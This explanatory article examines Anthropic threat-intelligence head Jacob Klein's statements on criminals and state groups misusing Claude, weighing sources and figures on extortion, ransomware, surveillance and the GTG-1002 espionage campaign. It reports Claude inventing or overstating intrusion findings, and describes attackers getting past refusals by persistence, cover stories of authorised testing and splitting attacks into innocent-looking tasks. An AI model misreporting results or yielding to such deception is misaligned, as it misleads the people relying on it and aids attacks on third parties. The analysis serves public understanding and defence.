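# Jacob Klein's public statements on AI-enabled cybercrime

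## Who Jacob Klein is and where the statements come from

Jacob Klein is head of threat intelligence at Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude. Threat intelligence means finding out who is attacking, how and why, so that others can defend themselves. Klein's team investigates criminals and state hackers who use Claude. Since August 2025, Klein has been the company's named spokesperson for the team's findings.

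Speaker biographies from the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, and on the RSA Conference's *Jacob Klein* page give the same account of Klein's career. Klein was a strategic threat intelligence manager at Google, including during the 2020 US election and the COVID-19 pandemic, and shaped Google's approach to countering violent extremism. Klein then built the trust and safety organisation at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, before moving to Anthropic.

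Most of Klein's public statements concern AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out a long series of actions. Someone who asks a chatbot for a password-guessing script still has to run it, read the output and decide what to try next, while an agent can do all of that itself, repeatedly. In the main cases of 2025, attackers misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can write and run programs.

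Security experts disagree about three points in Klein's account of these cases. The first is who can now carry out attacks, particularly whether agents let unskilled people or small groups do what used to take a trained team. The second is how much of an attack the agent carries out without a person, and how fast that is changing. The third is what defenders can do with the findings Anthropic publishes.

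### What the team does and what it can see

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page divides the team's work into six steps. The team detects suspicious activity through automated tools, the company's enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators then establish what the user was doing and how, and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. They ban the accounts. Anthropic uses what they learn in its policies and its classifiers, the automated filters that flag or block suspected misuse. The team also shares some of it with governments, other investigators and the public. According to both speaker biographies, the team also attacks Anthropic's safeguards to find new ways around them.

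Detection is hard because misuse can look a lot like ordinary use. Klein and a colleague gave an example in an August 2025 company video. (A Hugging Face user, k3nn3dy, posted a transcript in *pipelinetesting*.) North Koreans had obtained remote technical jobs at Western companies under false identities and were using Claude to keep them. Only about 10% of what the team saw looked suspicious, such as invented CVs and help with interview questions. Much of the rest was coding work, or questions like what a muffin is. So the team also looked at the internet infrastructure behind the accounts, which investigators in government and industry were already tracking. In another case, the team connected activity on Claude to ransomware advertisements on underground forums.

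Attribution also relies on outside knowledge. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) explains that the company labels the actors it tracks GTG, for Generative Threat Group. GTG-1002 is the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, and Anthropic considers it Chinese state-sponsored. Klein gave some of the reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*: the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, the targets fitted the interests of China's Ministry of State Security, and the operators kept office hours and took weekends off. He said there was further evidence that could not be made public, so outsiders can only partly check the attribution.

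The team has its clearest view of the conversation between attacker and model. An agent issues commands and reads the results, so an attacker who runs one on Claude leaves Anthropic a record of both. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used this kind of material from 832 banned accounts. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. Claude graded each user's technical skill from the prompts and the use of tools.

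The team sees much less of what happens outside Claude. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a post of 13 November 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that it has visibility only into the use of Claude. It added that the case "probably reflects consistent patterns" across other leading models, which is reasonable but still a guess.

Downloadable models are probably the bigger gap, since a developer usually cannot see how people use a model on their own computers. In the Axios article *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Sabin, 2026), Klein said that some actors had moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards or enforcement created too much friction. The government of Mali ended up running its surveillance platform locally on other models. A ban can therefore leave an operation running where Anthropic cannot see it. For the same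 reason, the team's cases overrepresent people willing to use a closely watched American product.

Inside a victim's network, the team can follow only what passes through Claude, plus whatever victims and partners tell it. In the extortion case that Anthropic published in August 2025, for example, it was unclear how many victims paid. The demands ranged from roughly $75,000 to more than $500,000, according to Awesome Capital (2025), a blog that quotes NBC News's story at length. Claude's output can also be wrong. Anthropic acknowledged that during the GTG-1002 campaign Claude sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as secret. A log in which Claude reports a successful theft is therefore weaker evidence than confirmation from the victim.

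Anthropic has not given a total against which to measure these cases either. Klein said in the video that such cases were "very rare" on the platform. But Martin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, an article for the news site The Record, that the September 2026 report lacked broader figures on the scale of misuse. The 832 accounts do not provide those figures, because Guru and colleagues selected them from a larger number of bans for having enough detail to classify. The team's material is good evidence that a kind of attack has happened, but much poorer evidence of how common it is.

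### The statements in date order

Klein made nearly all of his statements around the release of Anthropic publications, which supplied the cases and most of the figures. He gave the first interviews when Anthropic (2025) issued a threat intelligence report in August. Alex Moix, Ken Lebedev and Klein wrote the report, according to Witts (2025) in the Expert Insights article *Anthropic*. Klein discussed it with NBC News and The Verge. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* excerpts the Verge interview.

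The November 2025 disclosure of GTG-1002 led to a second round of interviews. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and Klein also spoke to CyberScoop, VentureBeat and Matteo Wong of The Atlantic. In an excerpt in Briefly's *Chatbots Are Becoming Really, Really Good Criminals*, Klein explains "agentic" abilities as the capacity to take an extended series of actions. Wong also sought outside views, including those of the computer scientists Giovanni Vigna and Dawn Song, according to ACTION, a research institute at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

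No new report accompanied Klein's April 2026 keynote, but he used it to announce one. SiliconANGLE's *Mythos remains a mystery as security world faces rising threats* (2026) is the fullest account of the keynote. The Axios interview appeared in September, on the same day as Anthropic's next threat report. Vicens and Baptista (2026) covered that report for Reuters in *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*. Besides cybercrime, the report dealt with biological weapons research and attempts by Chinese competitors to extract Claude's capabilities.

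| Date | Occasion | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Threat intelligence report by Moix, Lebedev and Klein | Criminal misuse of Claude, including extortion, ransomware and fraud |
| August 2025 | Anthropic video with Klein and an investigator | The same cases, and how the company looks for misuse |
| August 2025 | Interviews with The Verge and NBC News | The extortion case |
| November 2025 | Interviews with The Wall Street Journal, CyberScoop and VentureBeat | GTG-1002 |
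| Late 2025 | Interview with The Atlantic | GTG-1002 |
| 20 April 2026 | Keynote at a SANS summit near Washington | A year of changes in the misuse of Claude |
| 3 June 2026 | Study by Guru and colleagues | Techniques and risk levels of banned accounts |
| 10 September 2026 | Axios interview with Sabin | State surveillance with Claude |

### How far to trust each kind of source

Klein speaks for Anthropic, which has conflicting interests in publicizing the misuse of its product, Claude. Stories about criminals using Claude are bad publicity, and Anthropic could have said nothing. But a story in which Claude does the work of a whole hacking team also advertises its capabilities. In its November post, Anthropic described the attack and then immediately asked why it should keep releasing such models. It answered that defenders need them.

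For this reason, Klein's remarks deserve most weight where they contradict or qualify Anthropic's main claims, as several do in the CyberScoop interview. Anthropic had just announced what it believed was the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". Klein told CyberScoop that people had done the hard work of building the system around Claude, and that the operation was not fully automatic. The interview is probably the most useful single source for Klein's own views, because the quotations are long and readers can see what they refer to. The reporter's framing is less dependable, since the reporter opens by saying that at least 30 organisations were breached, whereas Anthropic reported that about thirty were targeted and a small number breached.

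The reports are better than any interview for what Anthropic claims as fact, but they are poor evidence of what Klein personally thinks. The August 2025 report and the June 2026 study each have three authors, so a sentence from either is best read as the team's position. The study also has the advantage of explaining its method and that method's weaknesses. Guru and colleagues acknowledge, for instance, that better detection may account for part of the rise in risk they measured. Outsiders cannot inspect the underlying accounts, though.

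VentureBeat's article needs more care because its opening sentence, which it presents as something Klein told VentureBeat, appears word for word in Anthropic's post of 13 November. The sentence describes attackers splitting their work into "small, seemingly innocent tasks". Perhaps Klein or a press officer supplied the company's text in reply to a question, or perhaps the writer credited the post to Klein. Either way, the sentence shows how Anthropic described the attack but isn't independent testimony. The article also contains some of the most sweeping remarks credited to Klein, including that work which once required specialised skills "now requires basic prompting knowledge". These may well come from a real conversation, but the copied sentence is a reason not to rely much on them unless Klein said something similar elsewhere.

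The company video has a different problem, because it is hard to tell who is talking. It features Klein, an investigator introduced only as Alex (very likely Alex Moix, the report's co-author) and a host from Anthropic's communications team. The transcript from k3nn3dy marks a change of speaker only with a dash, and some lines break off partway. Klein's self-introduction, which includes the remark about rarity, is safe to attribute to him. Anyone who wants to credit another line to Klein should check it against the video first.

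The SANS Institute's short official abstract for the April 2026 keynote and a SiliconANGLE journalist's report on it give different numbers. The abstract refers to nearly 600 banned actors, while SiliconANGLE reports that Klein described 800 whom the company had mapped against MITRE techniques. The dataset probably grew between the abstract and the talk, since the published study has 832 accounts. SiliconANGLE also describes an extortionist of mid-2025 as a Russian cybercriminal, but in the reporter's paraphrase, not a direct quotation. This is apparently the same person about whom Klein, in August 2025, would say only that the hacker seemed to be outside the United States.

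Many of Klein's best-known lines circulate second-hand, and some have changed in the copying. VentureBeat repeats Klein's remark to The Wall Street Journal that the hackers attacked "literally with the click of a button". The version in Technology Magazine (2026) is noticeably weaker because it also mentions "minimal human interaction" and a person who stepped in at a few points to approve, stop or question what Claude was doing. Witts merges two sentences of the August report and drops its statement that Anthropic's safeguards are generally effective. Accounts of the extortion campaign's length also differ. Gizmodo reports that it lasted over three months, while a speaker in Anthropic's video said that about 17 organisations were attacked within roughly one month.

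Anthropic's November post originally gave the speed of the GTG-1002 attack as thousands of requests per second. On 14 November, a day after publication, the company corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Technology Magazine still printed the original figure in its January 2026 issue, beside the quotation from Klein.

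## Do AI agents lower the barriers to attack?

Klein and Anthropic have made two different claims about who can now carry out attacks. One is that a skilled attacker with an AI agent can do what used to take a team. The other is that people without the skills can now do what used to take years of training. Coverage tends to merge the two, probably because both would make attacks cheaper. But if agents mainly help skilled attackers, roughly the same people will carry out attacks and each will reach more victims. If agents also make up for missing skill, there will be many new attackers.

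Klein's August 2025 remark to The Verge, which OODA Loop reproduces, is about skilled people. He said that "a sophisticated actor" can now do alone what would have required "maybe a team". Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), which Klein co-wrote that month, goes further, stating that people with "few technical skills" had used AI for complex work, such as developing ransomware, that once took years of training. The remark that "basic prompting knowledge" is now enough goes further still, but it comes from the VentureBeat article with the copied sentence. Klein also told VentureBeat that state-level capability was within reach of "any mid-sized criminal group". That claim is much more modest, since such a group presumably has some skilled members.

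Anthropic has encouraged the confusion. In its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the passage headed "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" is mostly about labour and tools. The cases that follow include a Russian espionage operation and suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an established extortion group, and neither seems to involve beginners. CyberScoop's headline, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, is about the attacker's size, but the article's first sentence describes skill as an advantage that state hackers have now lost.

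### One attacker doing the work of a team

The data extortion case in Anthropic's August 2025 report is the best evidence for what Klein told The Verge. In data extortion, an attacker steals data and threatens to publish it, but doesn't lock the victim's files as ransomware does. Anthropic reported that the attacker used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, religious institutions and a defence contractor.

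Claude helped at nearly every stage. It searched for vulnerable systems, helped the attacker break in and move through the networks, and sorted the stolen records. It then estimated the data's value and drafted ransom notes, some for more than $500,000, that cited each victim's finances and the regulators it might have to answer to. One victim was a church. A speaker in Anthropic's August 2025 video (transcript on Hugging Face) said that Claude found the donor records and suggested threatening to reveal who had given and how much.

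Extorting a company takes several skills. Someone who can break into a network may be poor at reading the company's accounts or writing a persuasive threat in the victim's language, so criminals have usually specialised. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes a criminal economy in which some groups sell access to systems they have compromised and others rent out networks of infected machines. An attacker who can do most of these jobs with one agent has less need to hire anyone or share the proceeds.

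Accounts differ on whether the campaign lasted one month or three, and any estimate of how much labour Claude saved depends partly on the answer. Both accounts could be right if the campaign lasted three months and Anthropic counted only recent victims. But if there were only 17 victims in three months, the attacker worked at about a third of the speed that the one-month figure implies.

The claim also depends on the number of attackers, which is uncertain. The Verge referred to a "cybercrime ring" in the passage that OODA Loop excerpts. However, Gizmodo's *Chatbot’s Crime Spree Used AI to Grab Bank Details, Social Security Numbers* reports that Klein said the campaign appeared to come from an individual. Klein is better placed to know, but Anthropic sees accounts and conversations, and several people can share an account.

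The attacker was probably not a beginner, though. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) calls this person a "sophisticated cybercriminal". The attacker also gave Claude a file with preferred methods, priorities for choosing targets and a cover story about authorised security testing. Writing such a file would be hard without knowing how a break-in usually goes. Claude made many of the decisions, and a speaker in the video described the human contribution as "gentle steering", but steering is easier for someone who can tell when the agent has made a mistake.

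The case supports the claim about skilled attackers fairly well, but it gives little support to another remark in the same video, that someone "vibe hacking" (directing an agent in ordinary language to carry out a break-in) doesn't need the technical skills to write or run code. Nobody outside the investigation knows how far this attacker would have got without Claude. An experienced extortionist with ready-made tools might have reached some of the 17 victims anyway. It is also unclear how many victims paid, so the profit is unknown.

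### People who seemed to lack the skills

The August 2025 report describes two cases in which Claude apparently supplied skills the user lacked. One is the North Korean remote-job fraud, a kind of scheme that predates today's AI models. Anthropic reported that the regime used to train these workers for years, at institutions such as Kim Il Sung University, and that this probably limited how many it could deploy. The workers in the 2025 case seemed unable to write basic code or handle professional English on their own. They asked Claude how to check whether a programming language was installed, how to set up a project and what an emoticon meant. About 80% of their use of Claude was consistent with already having a job.

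These questions are quite good evidence about the workers' grasp of the language and culture, since a fluent speaker who knew the country would have little reason to ask them. The evidence about coding skill is weaker, because many competent programmers now hand their work to an AI model. When one speaker in the video said the workers would paste in a whole project plan and ask how to begin, another answered, "I mean, I do that too now." The speakers also said that some of these workers had a reputation as high performers and that several people might be doing a single job, so the person typing basic questions may have had more capable colleagues.

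Holding a job under a false name is also different from breaking into a computer network. The workers mostly used Claude for ordinary software development, which it is sold to do. They did not have to get past refusals to write malware or adapt while a defender tried to shut them out. The case shows that AI can remove a training bottleneck in a fraud that already has a state behind it, but it does not show that the same workers could have carried out the extortion campaign.

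The ransomware seller fits the claim about unskilled attackers more closely. The seller, apparently based in the UK, had advertised on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The ransomware cost $400, a kit with software to manage victims cost $800, and a tool to hide programs from security products cost $1,200. Anthropic described the seller as having "only basic coding skills" and as unable to build or repair the core components without Claude. According to the video, Claude often refused, and the seller kept trying until it produced the code. If Anthropic's assessment is right, the seller made up for much of their lack of expertise by persisting.

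But Anthropic did not report how many kits the seller sold, whether any buyer used one successfully or how the product compared with its competitors. Criminals without technical skills could buy or rent ransomware before AI agents existed. Claude seems to have lowered the barrier to becoming a supplier, which could still do harm by making kits cheaper or more varied, but doesn't give the public a new ability to attack.

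Another case in Anthropic's report shows how hard it is to judge skill from conversations with Claude. A Russian-speaking malware developer relied heavily on Claude to write the code, as the ransomware seller did, but Anthropic judged that the developer knew the internals of Windows well. The heading for both cases includes the words "no-code malware". A user who leaves all the coding to Claude may be unable to code or may just be saving time, and investigators have to decide which from the quality of the instructions.

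Evidence from outside Anthropic mostly goes against the claim about beginners. Hughes and colleagues drew on more than 100 million posts and messages from the cybercrime underground, covering over 15 years. They found that AI coding tools mostly helped skilled people, often with generic programming, and that less skilled people got little from them compared with ready-made scripts. Beginners also valued the company and status they got from learning with other hackers, which a chatbot could not provide. The more disruptive uses were in areas that criminals had already automated heavily, such as social media bots and manipulating search results.

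This research is limited to the forum-based underground, so it leaves out state hackers and serious organised crime. Forum users may also say little about a method that is earning them money, and a study published in March 2026 provides little evidence about agents released since. Even so, it covers a far broader population than Anthropic's case studies, which Anthropic describes as notable and novel examples rather than typical misuse. Hughes and colleagues also warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon.

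GTG-1002, the most famous case, also does not support the claim about beginners, because Anthropic called the operation "well-resourced" and "professionally coordinated", and people had built the system around Claude.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases can't show whether skill matters less in general. The best attempt at a broader answer is the June 2026 study by Guru and colleagues. They examined 832 banned accounts from March 2025 to March 2026 and recorded 13,873 observations covering 482 MITRE ATT&CK techniques. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts.

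| Part of the score | Points | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, outside intelligence about the actor, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the harm requested, and how risky the interface is |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

"Vulnerability" here is mainly about Claude and has little to do with the victim's weaknesses. An account gets more points for using an interface that can automate actions, such as Claude Code.

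Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead. Suppose someone builds working malware with Claude and gets 30 points for threat and 30 for vulnerability, but investigators find no victim and give no points for impact. Multiplying the scores would give zero, while adding them gives 60. Adding makes sense for a company that wants to catch people before they do damage. But it also means, as Guru and colleagues point out, that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

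The most widely reported result is that the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Skill was a poor guide to risk. The risk score already included skill, so Guru and colleagues removed it and compared skill with the rest of the score. The correlation was only 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in graded skill therefore account for roughly 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score.

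The number of techniques also differed surprisingly little. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users applied AI to about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled to about 20. Anthropic concluded that AI can now do work inside a victim's network for people who lack the knowledge to do it themselves.

Most accounts did not use Claude that way, however. While 69% used it to develop capabilities, mostly malware, only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to others inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Guru and colleagues did see some shift towards later stages of attack over the year. Observations of account discovery, where an intruder looks for valid accounts on a compromised system, rose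 by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%.

The techniques were mostly familiar. Verizon used part of the same data in its annual data breach report, and TechTarget reported that fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. This is evidence against the idea that AI is inventing new kinds of attack, but it is weaker evidence about barriers, because a common technique can still be too difficult for a beginner.

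### Whether the study shows that skill matters less

The weak correlation is suggestive, but some of it could come from including only accounts with enough detail to map. A beginner who asks for malware, gets a refusal and gives up leaves little to map, so the beginners in the sample are probably unusually persistent or successful. Some of the most skilled attackers may also be missing, because they hid their purpose well or had moved to models that Anthropic can't observe. Leaving out both groups would make skill look less important than it is.

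Claude's grading of skill is another problem. Claude might mistake an expert who gives an agent short, casual instructions for an amateur, or overrate a beginner whose agent chose good tools. Random mistakes of this kind weaken a correlation even when the real relationship is strong. Guru and colleagues found that the ranking of accounts hardly changed when they left skill out of the score, which is reassuring about the ranking but doesn't show that Claude graded skill correctly. A comparison with grades from human investigators would help.

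The rise from 33% to 56% is even harder to interpret. Besides better detection, improvements in Claude could have raised the scores. One part of the score measures how far the model can enable the harm requested, so the same request from the same person could score higher with a more capable model. That would be a real increase in danger, but it would not mean that the attackers had become less skilled. A percentage of selected accounts also can't show that the number of attackers is growing, although the study lists that growth among its key findings.

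Guru and colleagues gave only one sentence to the result that would bear most directly on beginners. They wrote that more low-skilled and mid-skilled users applied AI to live operations as well as preparation in the second half of the year. They did not give a figure for these users or break down the 54 lateral-movement accounts by skill. Anthropic's conclusion would be much stronger if many of the 54 accounts belonged to beginners who got further than they could have alone. If nearly all belonged to experienced users, the study would mainly support what Klein told The Verge. ITPro assumed the first, more dramatic reading in its headline, *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar for up-and-coming hackers*.

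The study's biggest gap is the lack of a comparison with attackers who do not have AI. Anthropic defines "uplift" as how much more harm an actor causes with AI than without it, and all 832 accounts used AI. Guru and colleagues suggest that using 16 techniques might have been a sign of a well-resourced operation five years ago, but they offer no data from that time. The technique count also doesn't show what worked, since a user can ask for help with a technique and then fail at it.

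There is good evidence that agents let skilled attackers do more, though nobody has measured how much more. The evidence that agents turn unskilled people into effective attackers is much weaker. The example of the ransomware seller makes this plausible for some kinds of malware, and the study is consistent with it, but neither provides a confirmed case of a beginner using an agent to break into a well-defended organisation.

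### Cheaper surveillance

In his most recent and more careful claim about labour, Klein told Sabin of Axios in September 2026 that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient, rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target. Individual officials or contractors could automate work that once needed teams of analysts. "They're effectively automating parts of the job within the intel apparatus," Klein said.

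The cases fit that description. In Mali, a single consultant working for the security authorities used Claude to build a system that gathered data from mobile operators and compiled dossiers on people. A religious affairs intelligence office in China went from using "many teams of analysts" to producing thousands of investigations a month from one office. These governments already had the legal power, data access and desire to watch people, so AI mostly saved them staff time, as it did for the extortionist.

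Lower costs could still affect who is put under surveillance. An office that can afford only a hundred investigations a month has to choose its targets. If it can afford thousands, it may also investigate people who were of some interest but not enough to justify an analyst's time.

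## How autonomous are the attacks, and how fast is misuse changing?

Klein has twice described how hackers' use of Claude changed, both times with AI taking over more of the work. In the November 2025 interview with CyberScoop, he said that in March 2025 attackers were copying and pasting from a chatbot to make malware or phishing messages. After Anthropic released Claude Code, they used it to write scripts and other code more quickly. Klein called an espionage campaign that September "the most autonomous misuse we've seen".

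His April 2026 keynote used different early cases but also ended with the espionage campaign. Klein started with a lone user who built fairly unsophisticated ransomware in spring 2025, SiliconANGLE reported. The extortion campaign came two months later, and the espionage campaign in September. "The human here has become the supervisor," Klein said of the espionage campaign. Both histories therefore depend heavily on that one case.

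### The GTG-1002 campaign

GTG-1002 used Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. As many as four of the intrusions succeeded, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025). Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping it and banning accounts.

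The attackers deceived Claude about their purpose so it would cooperate. A person entered a target, and the group's own software framework divided the attack into tasks for several copies of Claude. Claude mapped the target's systems and looked for weaknesses, then waited for a person to approve the break-in. Once inside, it collected passwords and worked out which systems they opened. It also searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value, and a person approved what to take.

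Claude worked for much longer than the human operators. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes. Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per "hacking campaign", which seems to mean per target.

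Klein was describing different stages when he told The Wall Street Journal that the hackers attacked "literally with the click of a button" and told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part. An operator could start an attack with a click because someone had already connected Claude to a set of hacking tools, set up servers and written software to keep track of each attack.

That early work matters less the more often the group could reuse the framework. If building it took 300 hours and supervising each attack took one hour (both numbers are invented), the group would spend an average of 11 hours per target over 30 targets, but only two hours over 300. The remark about the button is a fair description of launching one more attack, but it leaves out the work of building the framework.

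Klein also told CyberScoop that a person reviewed Claude's list of a target's systems before Claude began testing them. The reporter described human review as "constant", which seems too strong when a person spent minutes checking hours of work, but Claude did need approval for the most important steps.

### What "80 to 90%" could mean

The best-known figure from the campaign is that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, but Anthropic and Klein have not always been clear about which work they mean. In the full report, Anthropic applied the figure to "tactical work" and estimated that people supplied 10 to 20% of "total effort". In its shorter post, the company applied it to the whole campaign. SiliconANGLE's account of the keynote refers to "actions". These descriptions differ because the campaign also included building the framework and choosing the targets, which were not tactical work.

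The 80 to 90% figure for Claude's share of the work is probably an investigator's rough estimate. Anthropic has not published the calculation. The figure could be a count of actions, since Anthropic cites the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but a simple count would probably give a higher number. Six operator decisions for each of 30 targets make 180, compared with thousands of requests at the peak alone, which would put Claude's share above 90%. Claude's share of the working time is also higher, since at the midpoints of Anthropic's ranges the operator accounted for about 4% of that time in the first example and 5% in the second.

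Even an exact count of actions would be a poor measure of their difficulty. If an intrusion involved 90 routine checks and 10 hard judgements, and Claude did only the checks, it would have done 90% of the actions but nothing that required an expert. GTG-1002 was not as extreme as this, because Claude also wrote code to exploit weaknesses and decided where to try stolen passwords, but the percentage alone doesn't show that difference.

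Anthropic also treats the attack's speed, which reached several operations per second, as proof of autonomy. No person could type that fast, but an ordinary script can send requests at that rate. The speed is good evidence that software sent the requests and much weaker evidence about who or what made the decisions.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, made a related objection on LinkedIn, which CyberScoop quoted. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack, but wrote that it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done anyway. She also wanted to know how often people had to intervene and how reliable the results were. Anthropic partly answered the question about intervention with its examples, but it published no error rate and no comparison with the same attack run by people using ordinary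 tools.

That comparison matters because GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, which already automate a lot of work. SecureWorld quoted Toby Lewis of the security company Darktrace describing the AI as "a smart coordinator for standard offensive tools". The June 2026 study supports this description. Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 techniques and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used a similar number. They put the difference down to how the group had Claude link the techniques together and choose what to do next.

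Claude's invented and overstated findings are another reason to be careful with the percentage. The shorter post mentions only occasional errors, but Anthropic wrote in the full report that Claude "frequently overstated findings". Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude sometimes claimed to have got into a system when it hadn't, "and that's what required the human review". So the human share of the work included catching false reports, which could otherwise have led the group to waste time on useless passwords. Failed logins and invented discoveries also add to the volume of AI activity without getting the attacker any further.

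Klein's estimate that the work would have taken "a team of about 10 folks" is in some ways more informative, because it compares the attack with one carried out without AI. But he did not explain how he reached it, and Anthropic has not disclosed how many operators took part. The two estimates may not be independent, because replacing ten people with one or two would cut the staff by 80 to 90%. Klein's more modest conclusion, that an operator could "scale themselves fairly dramatically" but was still needed, has better support than either number.

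### Why Anthropic blames a Chinese state group

Anthropic has "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group ran the campaign. Klein cited the infrastructure, the choice of targets and the operators' routine as evidence. He told CyberScoop that they mostly worked from 9am to 6pm "like a standard bureaucrat". According to the excerpt from The Atlantic in Briefly, they took their lunch break "like clockwork" and stopped during a major Chinese holiday.

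Office hours are decent evidence that the operators had regular jobs in that part of the world, but employees of a private contractor or people in other countries in the same time zone would keep the same hours. The holiday narrows the possibilities further, although neither article names it. China's National Day holiday begins on 1 October, after Anthropic's ten days of bans, so presumably the operators took an earlier holiday or the activity lasted longer than the report implies.

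The infrastructure could be much stronger evidence if the attackers used servers that investigators had already tied to a Chinese group, but Anthropic has not published those details. A spokesman for the Chinese Embassy in Washington told The Wall Street Journal that tracing cyberattacks is complex and accused the United States of using cybersecurity to "smear and slander" China. He offered no alternative explanation of the evidence, but most of it is private.

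Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found the choice of Claude strange. She told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group could have used a private model, and that a large American company was likely to notice the activity. Saade concluded that the hackers "did want to be seen", perhaps to show the US government that they could do what it feared.

This is possible, but the group may have thought that Claude Code was the best tool available and that nobody would catch them in time. They did get into several organisations before being caught. The choice also looks less strange given that, in September 2026, Anthropic reported that a suspected Russian espionage group and a group of Chinese-speaking operators had used Claude too. They are unlikely all to have wanted publicity. Saade's point is a good reason to wonder about the motive, but it is only weak evidence against the attribution.

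### The cases of 2026

Saade also asked whether greater speed and scale were enough to make hackers choose AI models over other kinds of automation, given the models' limitations. In spring 2026, it was still reasonable to think that few hackers had handed whole attacks over to AI. Jiwon Lim argued in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, that autonomous attacks remained "largely aspirational". Lim considered GTG-1002 one of the first confirmed cases but thought that a breach of nine Mexican government agencies was more representative. In that breach, a single capable operator directed every stage and used Claude Code and ChatGPT to work faster.

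Anthropic's September 2026 report makes this view look dated. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. The table compares four of these cases.

| Group | What AI did with little or no supervision | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, suspected Russian state espionage | Rebuilt malware that security products had detected; renewed stolen access | Chose each target and adjusted the automated workflows |
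| GTG-50014, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Nearly all the work in a 34-hour theft affecting more than 40 organisations | Set general goals, such as finding valuable data |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking espionage operators | Searched for software flaws; collected public documents on a schedule | Developed the system, read the results and joined in some intrusions |
| GTG-50020, Russian-speaking criminals | Tested web applications and exploited the flaws it found | Set the scope of the attack on each target |

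The Russian case goes beyond GTG-1002 because the agents responded to what defenders did as well as working through an attack. When a security product detects a piece of malware, the attacker normally has to stop and change it. GTG-20006 used agents to check for detections and rebuild the malware until it was no longer detected. Anthropic warned that capable attackers could, "at least in theory", get around new detections faster than defenders produced them.

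Some of the 2026 groups also used attack frameworks that anyone can download. This weakens the main qualification Klein gave CyberScoop in 2025, because a group that downloads a framework doesn't have to build one, which he called the hardest part. Operators may still need skill to adapt a downloaded framework, and Anthropic did not measure how much work the public versions saved.

Anthropic found that human attackers were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from what they stole. It also pointed out that more autonomous attacks are not necessarily more harmful, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. Greater autonomy did not guarantee success either. GTG-50020 attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never got access to it.

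When the September report came out, Klein attributed new risks to better models. He said in Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that models a year earlier "just wouldn't be as good" at improving drone or missile software. That claim is about weapons development, so it only indirectly supports the idea that hacking had become more autonomous. Anthropic's November 2025 post is more relevant. It reported that models' cyber capabilities, as measured by tests, had doubled in six months, but attackers' use of those capabilities may have grown faster or slower.

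### Whether a few cases can show a rate of change

Klein's history lists the most striking cases his team had found, and such a list can show progress even when typical behaviour stays the same. Suppose one malicious user in 1,000 builds an elaborate attack framework, and this proportion never changes. A team that investigates 200 malicious users has about an 18% chance of finding at least one such framework. If it investigates 2,000, the chance rises to about 86%. The team would probably report its first case after expanding its work, even though attackers had not changed.

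The cases also involve very different attackers. Klein's keynote went from a lone ransomware maker to an extortionist to a well-resourced state group, which would probably have run the most elaborate operation in any year. Comparisons with 2026 have the same problem. A lone hacktivist in the September report got inside at least 14 of 42 targets (33%), compared with about 13% for GTG-1002. But the hacktivist attacked political parties, media outlets and their software suppliers, which may have had weaker defences than large technology companies.

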